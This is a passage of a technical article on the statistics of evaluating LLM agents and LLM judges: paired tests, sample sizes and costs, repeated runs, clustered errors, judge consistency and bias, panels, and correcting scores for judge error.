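Let $D_i$ be the rewrite's score on task $i$ minus the current instruction's score. With a perfect judge again, $D_i^2$ is 1 when the two versions' scores differ and 0 otherwise, so its mean is $q$, the share of tasks on which they differ. Variance is the mean square minus the squared mean, so $\mathrm{Var}(D) = q - \Delta^2$, which is 0.1984 in the invented example.

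With separate tasks, the two variances add instead, giving 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.4704. On 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points when the tasks are paired and 6.9 when they are not. Even the smaller figure exceeds the true gain of four points, so the rewrite, although better, would score below the current instruction in about one in six paired tests.

Teams lose the benefit of pairing if they compare versions by checking whether the intervals around their scores overlap. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for German public administration, ranked 39 models, and on question answering the 95% intervals did not overlap for only 2 of the 38 neighbouring pairs. The models had answered the same questions, so a paired test might have separated more of them.

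### The number of tasks and the bill

A test at the two-sided 5% level accepts a difference as real only if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Two equally good versions would pass that threshold 5% of the time. Power is the probability that a real difference passes it. For 80% power, the true gain must lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, or 2.80 in all. Solving for the number of tasks gives

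$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\mathrm{Var}(D)}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{7.85 \times 0.1984}{0.0016} \approx 970.$$

The paired comparison takes two runs per task at $0.50 each, so it costs about $970. Without pairing, the variance of 0.4704 leads to about 2,300 tasks per version and a bill of $2,300. The paired cost varies a good deal with the size of the gain and the share of disagreements:

| True gain | Versions disagree on | Paired tasks | Cost |
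|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 20% of tasks | 240 | $240 |
| 4 points | 20% of tasks | 970 | $970 |
| 2 points | 20% of tasks | 3,900 | $3,900 |
| 4 points | 8% of tasks | 380 | $380 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many runs. An edit that wins 6% of tasks and loses 2% takes far fewer runs to confirm than one that wins 12% and loses 8%, although both gain four points.

The company won't know $q$ in advance. It can estimate $q$ with a small pilot or start from a rule of thumb in Wang (2025), *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Across many pairs of models with one answer per question, the paired variance was close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is one model's accuracy. For the company that is 0.24, so it would need about 1,200 tasks. *evalci* (2026), a library for comparing evaluation results, can do the calculation, but its standard formula treats the two versions as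 independent. For paired tasks, its simulation option is the better choice because it accepts a correlation between the two versions.

Eighty per cent power at the 5% level is a research convention, and a team may reasonably want a looser standard. If the company kept whichever instruction scored higher, about 340 tasks would be enough for the rewrite to score higher 95% of the time. But under that rule, a rewrite with no effect would replace the current instruction about half the time.

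### When repeated runs help

The paired variance of 0.198 includes run noise from both versions. If the company's agent flips as often as the one in *WatchPoint*, each version has a run variance of 0.0575. Together they contribute 0.115, which leaves 0.083 for real differences between tasks. With $r$ runs of each version per task, the variance per task is

$$0.083 + \frac{0.115}{r}.$$

Unlimited repetition would thus divide the variance of the difference by about 2.4. It would divide the variance of a single version's score by only 1.3, from 0.24 to about 0.18. Repetition helps the comparison more because pairing cancels most of the variation in difficulty but none of the run noise.

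Two findings about repeated runs seem to conflict, partly because one concerns a single model's score and the other concerns paired differences between models. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems, with two prompts. They estimated that unlimited repetition could reduce the variance of one model's score by a median factor of 1.34, which narrows a confidence interval by 14%. Wang found that run noise usually exceeded task noise in paired differences, so averaging repeated answers helped a lot. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50% had to differ by about 11 points to reach significance without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and many answers per problem. Temperature may also contribute, since Zhou and colleagues used 0.3 and Wang found that run noise tended to exceed task noise between 0.7 and 1.

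If the company can get new tasks free, adding them is still cheaper than repeating runs. Running each version twice per task would reduce the number of tasks needed from 970 to about 690 but raise the cost to $1,380. Repeating runs becomes attractive when tasks run out, but with 200 tasks, no number of runs gives 80% power to detect a gain smaller than 5.7 points.

Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for averaging repeated runs. Miller imagines a true-or-false test in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The task variance is then 1/12 and the run variance 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always passes the questions where its chance was above 50% and always fails the rest. The run variance disappears, but the task variance rises to 1/4, which equals the old total, and averaging repeated runs can no longer reduce it.

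### When only a fixed set of tasks matters

Sometimes a team cares about particular tasks, such as 100 complaints that a contract lists as an acceptance test. The tasks are then no longer a sample of anything, and the task term disappears:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_R^2}{nr} + \frac{\sigma_J^2}{nrm}.$$

The team can now make the error as small as it likes by repeating runs. If the rewrite really is four points better on those 100 complaints, six runs of each version will give the team at least an 80% chance of detecting the difference and will cost $600.

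That result is weak evidence about other complaints. Across random sets of 100 tasks, the true gain has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.083/100}$, or 2.9 points. A rewrite that gains four points overall could therefore change the score on a given set by anywhere from about −2 to +10 points. The deployed agent will meet new complaints, so the company should normally keep the task term.

A common mistake is to treat repeated runs on the same problem as independent results. Zhou and colleagues had 495 results per model and prompt, five for each of 99 problems. If they had treated these as 495 independent results, the interval would have been about half the correct width for performance on new problems and about twice the correct width for performance on those 99 alone.

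### Tasks that come in groups

Repeated runs of one task are related, and different tasks can be related too. The company might write 97 complaints and phrase each in ten ways to reach 970 tasks. If the rewrite mishandles one complaint, it will probably mishandle most of its ten phrasings.

When tasks come in groups of $k$ and their differences have correlation $\rho$ within a group, the variance of the mean grows by a factor of $1 + (k-1)\rho$. With ten phrasings per group and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the 970 tasks are worth about 260 independent ones. The standard error is then 2.8 points instead of 1.4.

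Miller gives a formula that uses the groups directly. It first adds up the deviations within each group $c$, then squares and sums the group totals:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (D_i - \bar D)\Big)^2}.$$

When the errors in a group all have the same sign, they add up to a large total, which raises the standard error. Unrelated errors mostly cancel, so the formula gives nearly the ordinary result. Miller applied the single-score version to Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. Resampling also works, as long as a team resamples entire groups, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with questions and their paraphrases.

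### Succeeding on every attempt

Two agents with the same 60% average pass rate can behave very differently. One might always solve the same 60% of tasks and fail the rest, while the other might have a 60% chance of solving each task. If a customer makes the same request three times, the first agent handles all three correctly 60% of the time and the second only 22% (0.6³).

If $p_i$ is the chance of success on task $i$, the average success rate is the mean of $p_i$, and the rate of success on all $k$ attempts is the mean of $p_i^k$. Raising the overall pass rate to the power $k$ gives the wrong answer unless every task is equally hard. For the agent that Bjarnason and colleagues ran five times, it would give a rate of only 0.5% for success on all five attempts, but they measured 15.5%. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, models either passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of programming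 problems, so most of the variation there was also between tasks.

The two measures can favour different candidates. If the current instruction always passes the same 60% of tasks, and a rewrite passes each task with probability 0.64 on any attempt, the rewrite's average success is four points higher. But the rewrite passes a task three times in a row only 26% of the time, against 60% for the current instruction. A team should decide which measure matters before it starts optimising.

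The stricter measure also changes the number of runs, because a team must run each task at least $k$ times to estimate it directly. With $a$ successes in $r$ runs, an unbiased estimate for that task is the share of all possible selections of $k$ runs that contain only successes:

$$\binom{a}{k} \Big/ \binom{r}{k}.$$

With four successes in five runs, the estimated chance that all $k = 3$ runs succeed is 4/10. Cubing the observed success rate of 0.8 would give 0.51, but that method overestimates on average.

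### Giving more verdicts to uncertain outputs

A reliable verdict on a single output can take many calls. For each of 29 tasks, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) asked two small OpenAI models 50 times each which of two answers was better. On average, the models needed 11 verdicts for the majority to match that of all 50 with 95% probability. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, which makes this a hard test.

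When scores are averaged over many outputs, each output needs fewer verdicts because the errors partly cancel. When Dalerci and colleagues repeated their judge's gradings ten times, the 95% intervals for mean scores were only 0.9 to 2.1 points wide on a 100-point scale.

Saha and colleagues divide a fixed number of verdicts unequally among outputs. If output $i$ has verdict variance $\sigma_i^2$ and has received $n_i$ verdicts, their rule gives the next verdict to the output with the largest $\sigma_i^2/n_i$. The counts end up proportional to the variances, so every output has about the same standard error. The variances are unknown at first, so the practical version starts with an equal number of verdicts for each output, then applies the rule using a cautious upper estimate of each variance.

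Saha and colleagues tested the rule on 1,000 responses from HelpSteer2, a collection with human ratings. Two small judge models rated each response 30 times on each of four qualities, such as correctness, and the simulation drew from these stored ratings. With 50,000 verdicts, the rule reduced the largest error on any response by 16% to 36% compared with equal division. They say that the rule roughly halves the number of verdicts needed. In four of the eight combinations of judge and quality, 50,000 verdicts under the rule beat 100,000 divided equally; in the other four, the error was up to 22% larger. They also tuned a setting for the length of the equal phase, and with a badly chosen value the advantage at 50,000 verdicts almost disappeared.

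The rule is designed to limit the largest error on any one output, which suits a team that will act on individual scores. A comparison of two agents uses the mean score, and the ideal version of the rule estimates the mean no more accurately than equal division does. With $K$ outputs and $B$ verdicts, equal division gives each output $B/K$ verdicts, so the error variances sum to $K\sum\sigma_i^2/B$. Under the rule, each output has an error variance of $\sum\sigma_i^2/B$, so the $K$ variances have the same sum. The error of the mean is smallest when the number of verdicts for each output is proportional to its standard deviation $\sigma_i$.

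Suppose nine outputs have a verdict variance of 0.1, one has 2.1, and the company can buy 60 verdicts:

| Division of 60 verdicts | Noisy output | Each other output | Largest standard error | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 6 | 6 | 0.59 | 0.071 |
| Proportional to variance | 42 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.071 |
| Proportional to standard deviation | about 20 | about 4.4 | 0.32 | 0.055 |

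Even the best division reduces only the verdict term, which is usually a small part of the total. In the simulation, the equal phase alone used about 20 verdicts per response, and the full 50,000 verdicts came to 50 per response. At one cent each, 50 verdicts cost $0.50, as much as a complete judged run on a new task.

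## How consistent and how accurate is a model as a judge?

Collecting 50 verdicts on one reply gives a precise estimate of the judge's average score, but that average can still be wrong. How often it is wrong depends on the judge, the kind of output, and what the team asks the judge to do.

### Judging formats

In pointwise judging, the judge reads one output and scores it against a rubric, a written description of what the scores mean. A short rubric for the company's customer-service agent might be:

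- 5: The refund decision follows the policy, the reply answers every question, and the tone is courteous.
- 3: The decision follows the policy, but the reply misses a question or the tone is curt.
- 1: The decision breaks the policy, or the reply contradicts the order record.

The judge uses 2 and 4 for cases in between.

In pairwise judging, the judge reads two replies to the same complaint and picks the better one or declares a tie. This can pick up a difference too small to move a reply from a 4 to a 5, but the verdict doesn't show how large the difference is. If a rewrite makes six replies in ten better by 0.2 points and the other four worse by 2 points, it wins 60% of the comparisons even though the average reply is 0.68 points worse.

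Pairwise judging also needs a baseline. Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user requests, compares every model's answers with the same stored answers from an older model. An optimiser can use the incumbent's replies as its baseline, but win rates against different incumbents are not comparable.

In reference-based judging, the judge also receives a correct answer or a list of facts, and can score one output or compare two. The company could supply the order record and the refund rule that applies, so the judge can check the reply against them instead of working out the right decision itself.

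### Measuring agreement

A judge is repeatable if it gives the same verdict each time it judges the same output. Two judges agree if they give the same verdict on the same output. A judge is accurate if its verdicts match an outside standard, such as the opinion of qualified people or a checkable fact like whether a program runs. A judge that gives every reply a 3 is perfectly repeatable but useless, because its scores don't distinguish good replies from bad ones.

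Percentages make agreement look better than it is, because judges agree on some replies by chance. Two judges who each pass 90% of replies at random will agree on about 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It is 1 minus the ratio of the disagreement between ratings of the same reply to the disagreement expected after shuffling all the ratings among the replies. Perfect agreement gives 1 and shuffled ratings give about 0. If the two judges still pass 90% each but agree on 90% of replies, they disagree on 10% where shuffling would give 18%, so alpha is about 0.44.

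Alpha works for any number of raters, and on an ordered scale it can treat scores of 1 and 5 as a worse disagreement than scores of 4 and 5. Cohen's kappa similarly corrects for chance agreement, but between two raters. By convention, researchers treat an alpha above 0.67 as acceptable and above 0.8 as good.

### How often judges repeat themselves

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each on the same material with the same prompts and settings. On MT-Bench, where the judge compares two models' conversations with a user, alpha over the three runs was 0.265 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.507 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.563 for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3, the most consistent, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases. On the simpler task of deciding whether a summary was consistent with its article, alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.79.

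A majority vote over the three runs was 1.2 to 2.5 points more accurate on the summaries than a single run. Haldar and Hockenmaier also turned random sampling off, which makes the judge's answers repeatable, and concluded that this lowers accuracy. The evidence for that is weak, because accuracy without sampling was only 0.2 to 0.7 points below the average single run, no more than the standard deviation between runs. Accuracy was clearly lower only when compared with the majority vote, which takes three times as many calls.

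Yagubyan collected 50 repeated verdicts from each of two judges on each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common verdict on the same question, but the rate varied widely between questions. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, yet each judge exceeded 20% on eight questions. The worst question reached 56%, which is possible because the judge could also declare a tie. At temperature zero, the two judges' averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan randomised the order of the two answers between trials, so some of the differences may come from a preference for whichever answer came first.

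Yagubyan also had the judges score each answer separately, 50 times per answer. The two answers' mean scores differed by 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other on a 10-point scale, yet the same judges usually picked a winner when they compared the answers directly. Yagubyan concludes that pairwise judging overstates weak evidence. Another possible explanation is that the scale left too little room to show a difference, since both sets of answers averaged more than 9 out of 10. When a judge scored the same answer repeatedly, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6. The difference between two single scores therefore has a standard error of about 0.85, too large to detect a gap of 0.36, while the difference between two averages of 50 has a standard error of 0.12. A statistical test found no overall difference between the two sets of answers, but that could also happen if each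 set won clearly on some questions. A team can reasonably trust a pairwise verdict that holds up when the comparison is repeated, as long as it doesn't assume that a win means a large improvement.

Newer and larger judges are mostly more consistent, though not all of them are. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) stored the answers of ten models and had four judges assess them ten times at temperature zero. On Arena-Hard, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 gave different verdicts on 0.13% of comparisons, and two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 4.9%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 5% to 10%, depending on the benchmark. The platform may have reused some saved replies, which would make the judges look more stable than they are. With Gemini as the judge, the changed verdicts nearly cancelled out, and no model moved from beating the baseline to losing to it. With the Sonnet judges, the set of top three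 or top five models differed in about half of the pairs of runs.

*SkillForgeBench* (2026) tests agents that follow written skill descriptions, which is closer to the company's situation. Two runs of GPT-5.5 as the judge differed on 3.3% of 941 decisions about an agent's work, and each run differed from human judgments about as often. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), asking again changed the scores of 7 to 12 out of 1,152 items for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. This repetition was less controlled because the format of the requests had also changed, and the study may not have repeated the prompt for every item, so the true rate could be higher. The agents in *WatchPoint* flipped on more than 11% of tasks, so with a strong judge, most of the noise in an agent's score probably comes from the agent.

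### Changing the judge

Providers retire models, so a team will eventually have to replace its judge. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested the effect of changing judges in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. Their eight judges were four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2. They compared the judges' verdicts with human labels on four datasets, three of them pairwise.

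The step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately difficult pairs. It also raised accuracy on a sample of user preferences from the website Chatbot Arena. These were the only two significant gains in 18 upgrade comparisons, after correcting for the number of tests. Successive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points. On PandaLM, another set of pairs, the largest Qwen3 model was right 76.9% of the time and the smallest 77.9%. When Yang and colleagues added two judges from other companies, a different judge came first on each of the three pairwise datasets. A team that upgrades its judge therefore can't assume the new one will be better at judging the team's own kind of output.

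Two equally accurate judges can also disagree, because they make different mistakes. Dalerci and colleagues gave the same 200 outputs to GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 for each quality they measured. The spread of the three judges' scores for an output was two to four times the spread of one judge's repeated scores. Alpha between the judges was 0.68 for the factual correctness of short answers and 0.55 for that of summaries, which leave more room for interpretation. The judges' rankings of the outputs agreed no better than their scores, so the disagreement was not just a matter of one judge being harsher, which would have left the rankings the same.

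These disagreements can change which version ranks higher. In Ayyagari's tests on Arena-Hard, Gemini and the Sonnet judges ranked 18% to 29% of model pairs in opposite orders, although a length limit cut off some answers, which may have contributed. If the company replaces its judge partway through an optimisation, it should score the incumbent again with the new judge. If it has kept the incumbent's replies, it only has to pay for the new verdicts.

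### Agreement with people and with checkable answers

The broadest recent test of accuracy comes from Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, who ran 21 judges in March and April 2026. They used temperature zero and switched off the models' extended reasoning. MT-Bench provided human preferences, and JudgeBench provided 350 items with labels for objective correctness, in areas such as mathematics and coding. The table gives kappa for six of the judges, along with how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%:

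| Judge | Released | Kappa with people (MT-Bench) | Kappa with correct labels (JudgeBench) | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 4.5 points |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 5.3 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 19.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 3.8 points |
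| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 8.3 points |

Results for older judges understate what newer ones can do when there is a fact to check. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o agreed with 67% of the labels and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 96%. Judges' agreement with human preferences has barely changed in two years, perhaps because the people who gave those preferences often disagreed with each other. A good result on one benchmark is a poor predictor of results on another. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

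Norman and colleagues warn that percentages make judges look better than they are, since 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance agreement explains only part of that gap, because if it is one third, as they assume, 85% would give a kappa of about 0.77. They excluded cases that people had called a tie from the percentage but apparently not from kappa, which could account for much of the rest. Their kappas are more useful for comparing judges on one benchmark than as absolute measures of agreement.

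A judge can be repeatable and still biased, so measuring repeatability can't replace these comparisons. For example, a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability of the judges tested for it, 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and was also the most biased towards a position.

Tiwari found the same with pointwise scores in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026). GPT-2, a small language model, produced 300 responses to 100 questions, and nine people scored each response from 0 to 100. Two locally run judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, then scored every response three times with one rubric. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of responses, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But the correlation with the average human score was only 0.28 for Llama and 0.34 for Qwen, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line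 relationship. Averaging more repeats would have changed almost nothing, because each judge's scores barely varied between repeats.

Both judges also scored too generously, by an average of 23 points for Llama and 9.5 for Qwen. The low correlation is the bigger problem when comparing two instructions, because it means the judge often ranks responses differently from people. The correlation also varied by subject, and on mathematics it was 0.03 for Llama and 0.51 for Qwen.

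These judges were small models from 2024, and GPT-2 is a very weak model, so the percentages don't carry over to a strong judge reading an agent's replies. The human scorers also agreed unusually closely, with an average correlation of 0.97 between pairs of scorers, perhaps because many of the responses were plainly bad.

### Position, length and self-preference

Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good replies 58% of the time, a bias as large as GPT-5.4's in the table. If the company always shows the incumbent's reply first, an equally good rewrite will win only 42% of comparisons, and testing more tasks won't correct this. Showing the replies in random order turns the bias into noise. The company can also ask for a verdict in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as ties, which doubles the price of judging.

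The order of the answers can affect verdicts even when the share of wins is close to 50%, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Yang and colleagues reversed the answers in each LLMBar pair and counted how often the verdict changed. It changed on 32% of pairs with the smallest Qwen3 model and on 12% to 15% with the MiniMax models. Some of these changes would have happened without the reversal, because judges also vary when they repeat a comparison in the same order.

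The size of length bias depends on how researchers measure it. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length of two answers and the verdict for all 21 judges. They conclude that length matters much less than it did in studies from 2023. But a raw correlation doesn't separate the effect of length from that of answer quality. If the longer answers in a dataset tend to be slightly worse, a judge that favours length could still show no correlation.

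Yang and colleagues isolated the effect of length by adding a harmless passage with no useful content to answers. On their measure of length bias, the smallest Qwen3 model scored 0.55 and the MiniMax models about 0.13. This test is closer to what an optimiser might do, since a rewritten instruction can make replies longer without making them more useful.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour answers from its own model or model family. Recent studies give no firm figure for it. Ayyagari found one possible case on Arena-Hard, where only the Gemini judge ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above a large Qwen model, but answers cut off by the length limit could have affected that ranking. In Yagubyan's experiment, the GPT-4o-mini judge favoured response A on 21 of 29 questions. Yagubyan counts this as position bias, but GPT-4o-mini also wrote every response A, so self-preference could also explain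 the result.

Self-preference is probably the smallest of the three problems when both versions of an agent run on the same model, because it applies to both sets of replies and mostly cancels out. It matters more if the optimiser can change the model.

### Panels of judges

A team might hope to remove a judge's errors by asking several judges and taking a majority vote. How well this works depends on whether they make the same errors. Let $q$ be the chance that one verdict on a particular output is right. If three judges share this value and vote independently once the output is fixed, the majority is right with probability

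$$3\,\mathbb{E}[q^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[q^3],$$

where the averages run over all outputs. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time. If $q$ is 0.8 for every output, the errors are pure luck and the vote is right 89.6% of the time. If $q$ is 1 for 80% of outputs and 0 for the rest, all three judges fail on the same outputs, and the vote stays at 80%.

Real judges are much closer to the second case. Yang and colleagues use a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, to describe how $q$ varies. Its spread depends on ρ, the correlation between the judges' errors. They asked the same judge several times on LLMBar and estimated ρ at 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. In the 80% example, a majority vote is right only 80.5% of the time when ρ is 0.7. In their data, a formula that assumed independent errors was off by 7.8 points when predicting a typical panel's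 accuracy, and the version that included ρ was off by 0.8.

Yang and colleagues found that panels mixing model families under one prompt still did worse than independent errors would predict, although the models' different training should help. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models follow the norms of research integrity, suggests that two of the strongest judges may share errors. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with each other on 96.3% of about 20,500 responses. In a separate human audit of 1,000 responses, each agreed with the human consensus on only about 91%. With two possible labels and independent errors, two such judges would agree about 84% of the time. This evidence is only suggestive because the percentages come from different samples and the human consensus may sometimes be wrong.

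Letting two judges debate has a similar limit. When Yang and colleagues paired a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters with the much stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy after the debate was 89.7%, 24 points higher than in the first round. GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%, so adding the weaker judge and the debate brought no gain. The size of the increase is also uncertain, because the software replaced unreadable verdicts with a default choice and did not record how often.

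Panels are most useful when their members' biases differ. If one judge favours long replies and another favours short ones, their biases partly cancel, which is how using several judges and prompt wordings reduced the projected error in Messing's designs. Wording can matter as much as the choice of model. When Yagubyan rewrote the judge's prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Before paying for a panel, the company can have people label a sample of replies and check whether the judges misjudge the same ones.

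### When qualified people disagree

Careful reviewers will sometimes disagree about whether a reply sounds courteous, because that is partly a matter of taste, while whether it grants a refund that the policy forbids is a matter of fact. Haldar and Hockenmaier measured agreement between raters in SummEval, a collection of summaries that experts and paid online workers had rated. Among the experts, alpha was 0.80 for whether a summary was factually consistent with its article, 0.59 for fluency and 0.40 for relevance. Between experts and online workers, alpha was never above 0.25, so a judge that matched one group would disagree with the other.

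For such criteria, a correct score could mean at least three things. It could be the verdict of most members of a chosen group, or a proportion, such as 70% of support managers preferring the first reply. Or the company could replace the matter of taste with a rule, for example that the reply must apologise once and must not blame the customer. A rule is the easiest to check, but it captures only part of what people mean by courtesy. Choosing among these is part of defining the intended quality, which remains the team's job even with a better judge.

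Disagreement among reviewers also limits how often a judge can agree with any one of them. If 60% of reviewers prefer one reply and 40% the other, a judge can agree with a randomly chosen reviewer at most 60% of the time, by always giving the majority's verdict. If reviewers split 90 to 10 on half of the pairs and 60 to 40 on the rest, the maximum is 75%. Two randomly chosen reviewers would agree only 67% of the time, because they agree only when both side with the majority or both with the minority.

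A judge can therefore agree with people more often than people agree with one another, by predicting the majority view. This may explain why Yang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.62 for the best judge and 0.56 for the human reviewers on a set of 200 answers to technical questions. On PandaLM, by contrast, the reviewers reached 0.92 and the best judge 0.75, so differences in taste can't explain the judge's errors. On MT-Bench, Haldar and Hockenmaier's best judge had an alpha of 0.43 with people, compared with 0.48 between people, which leaves little room for improvement on that measure.

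Some of the disagreement between people may also be noise, since the same reviewer might answer differently on another day. Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that nobody was asked to rate the same item twice in the benchmarks they used. If the company has three support managers rate 100 replies, then rate some of them again a week later, it can estimate how often the managers disagree with each other and how often they change their own ratings. If each manager is consistent but they disagree with each other, the company has to decide whose standard the agent should meet. The rubric probably needs clearer wording before anyone uses it to grade a judge if managers change their own ratings.

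## When is an imperfect judge good enough to choose between candidates?

A judge can disagree with the support managers about many individual replies and still rank two instructions correctly, as long as its mistakes affect both in the same way. Suppose the invented company's judge passes 90% of good replies (its sensitivity, Se) and rejects 70% of bad ones (its specificity, Sp).

### Errors that shrink a difference

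With the current instruction, 60% of replies are good. The judge passes 90% of good replies and wrongly passes 30% of bad ones, so the current instruction scores 54% + 12% = 66%. With the rewritten instruction, 64% of replies are good, so it scores 57.6% + 10.8% = 68.4%. A true gain of 4 points therefore appears as a gain of 2.4 points.

In the earlier notation, J is the true share of good replies and μ the expected judge score. Then

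$$\mu = \mathrm{Se}\,J + (1-\mathrm{Sp})(1-J) = (1-\mathrm{Sp}) + d\,J, \qquad d = \mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1.$$

Here $d$ is 0.6, so every true difference shrinks to 60% of its size. If Se and Sp are the same for all candidates and the judge passes good replies more often than bad ones, $d$ is positive and the better candidate has the higher expected score.

The company needs more tasks when the judge is imperfect. With a perfect judge, about 970 tasks gave the company an 80% chance of detecting the rewrite's gain. The imperfect judge shrinks the measured gain and adds noise, because it sometimes passes one of two equally good replies and fails the other. If it errs independently on every reply, the paired variance rises from 0.198 to 0.343, and the company needs about 4,700 tasks for the same chance of detection. If the judge gave both replies the same verdict whenever both were good or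 both were bad, about 1,800 tasks would be enough.

### Errors that reverse a ranking

Suppose another candidate tells the agent to cite a policy clause in every reply. The share of good replies stays at 60%, but the bad ones look better supported, and the judge accepts 40% of them. This candidate scores 54% + 16% = 70%. It outscores both the current instruction, which produces just as many good replies, and the rewrite, which produces more.

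Testing on more tasks makes this mistake more likely. With 4,700 tasks, the company would find the false gain statistically significant more than 99% of the time.

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a paper from Spotify, separates the two kinds of error. If the judge has rates Se and Sp on the incumbent, and Se′ and Sp′ on the new candidate, the measured difference is

$$\mu' - \mu = d\,(J' - J) + (\mathrm{Se}'-\mathrm{Se})\,J' - (\mathrm{Sp}'-\mathrm{Sp})(1-J').$$

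The first term is a scaled-down version of the true difference. The other two are bias, and they add up to zero only if the judge is equally accurate on both candidates or the two terms happen to cancel. For the candidate that cites policy, the first term is zero and the last is 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04, which accounts for all four points.

A small difference in the judge's accuracy between two candidates can reverse their ranking. In Schultzberg's example, a change raises the true pass rate from 63% to 65%. The judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity on the old version. If its sensitivity drops to 87% on the new version, the measured pass rate falls by 0.25 points.

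The same formula shows how much the accuracy of the company's judge can vary before its scores become misleading. The measured gain disappears if the judge passes 86% of the rewrite's good replies instead of 90%. If the rewrite were worth eight points, sensitivity would have to fall by about seven points to hide the gain. A judge that is good enough to choose between candidates far apart in quality can therefore be useless for close ones, however many tasks the company runs. Length bias is one possible cause of such a fall in sensitivity.

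### Correcting the score with known error rates

If people label a sample of replies, the company can estimate Se and Sp and undo the shrinkage. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves the equation for μ to get the true pass rate:

$$J = \frac{\mu + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}{\mathrm{Se} + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}.$$

The formula gives (0.66 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 60%, for the current instruction and 64% for the rewrite. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

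The formula is accurate only if the judge's error rates in the labelled sample also hold for the candidate being scored. If the company labels only the current instruction's replies and applies those rates to the candidate that cites policy, it gets (0.70 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 66.7%. The correction then increases a false gain from 4 points to 6.7. With the judge's specificity on that candidate's replies, which is 60%, the formula gives 0.30 / 0.50, or the correct 60%.

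The correction also magnifies sampling error, because it divides by $d$. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected score as

$$\frac{1}{d^2}\left[\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n} + \frac{(1-J)^2\,\mathrm{Sp}(1-\mathrm{Sp})}{m_0} + \frac{J^2\,\mathrm{Se}(1-\mathrm{Se})}{m_1}\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of judged replies without labels, $m_0$ the number of labelled bad replies and $m_1$ the number of labelled good ones. Suppose the company labels 200 random replies, of which 120 are good, and judges an unlimited number of others. The corrected pass rate has a standard error of 4.4 points. If the company ignored the judge and simply averaged the 200 labels, the standard error would be 3.5 points.

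Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge does better than the labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, and even then the corrected judge does better only when the pass rate is in a range around 50%. None of the seven judges they examined met the conditions for this on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, but GPT-4.1-mini did on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

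### Prediction-powered inference

A second method starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust for luck in which replies people happened to label. It is called prediction-powered inference, and Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes a refined version of it, PPI++, as

$$\hat J = \bar y_{\text{lab}} + w\,(\hat\mu_{\text{all}} - \hat\mu_{\text{lab}}).$$

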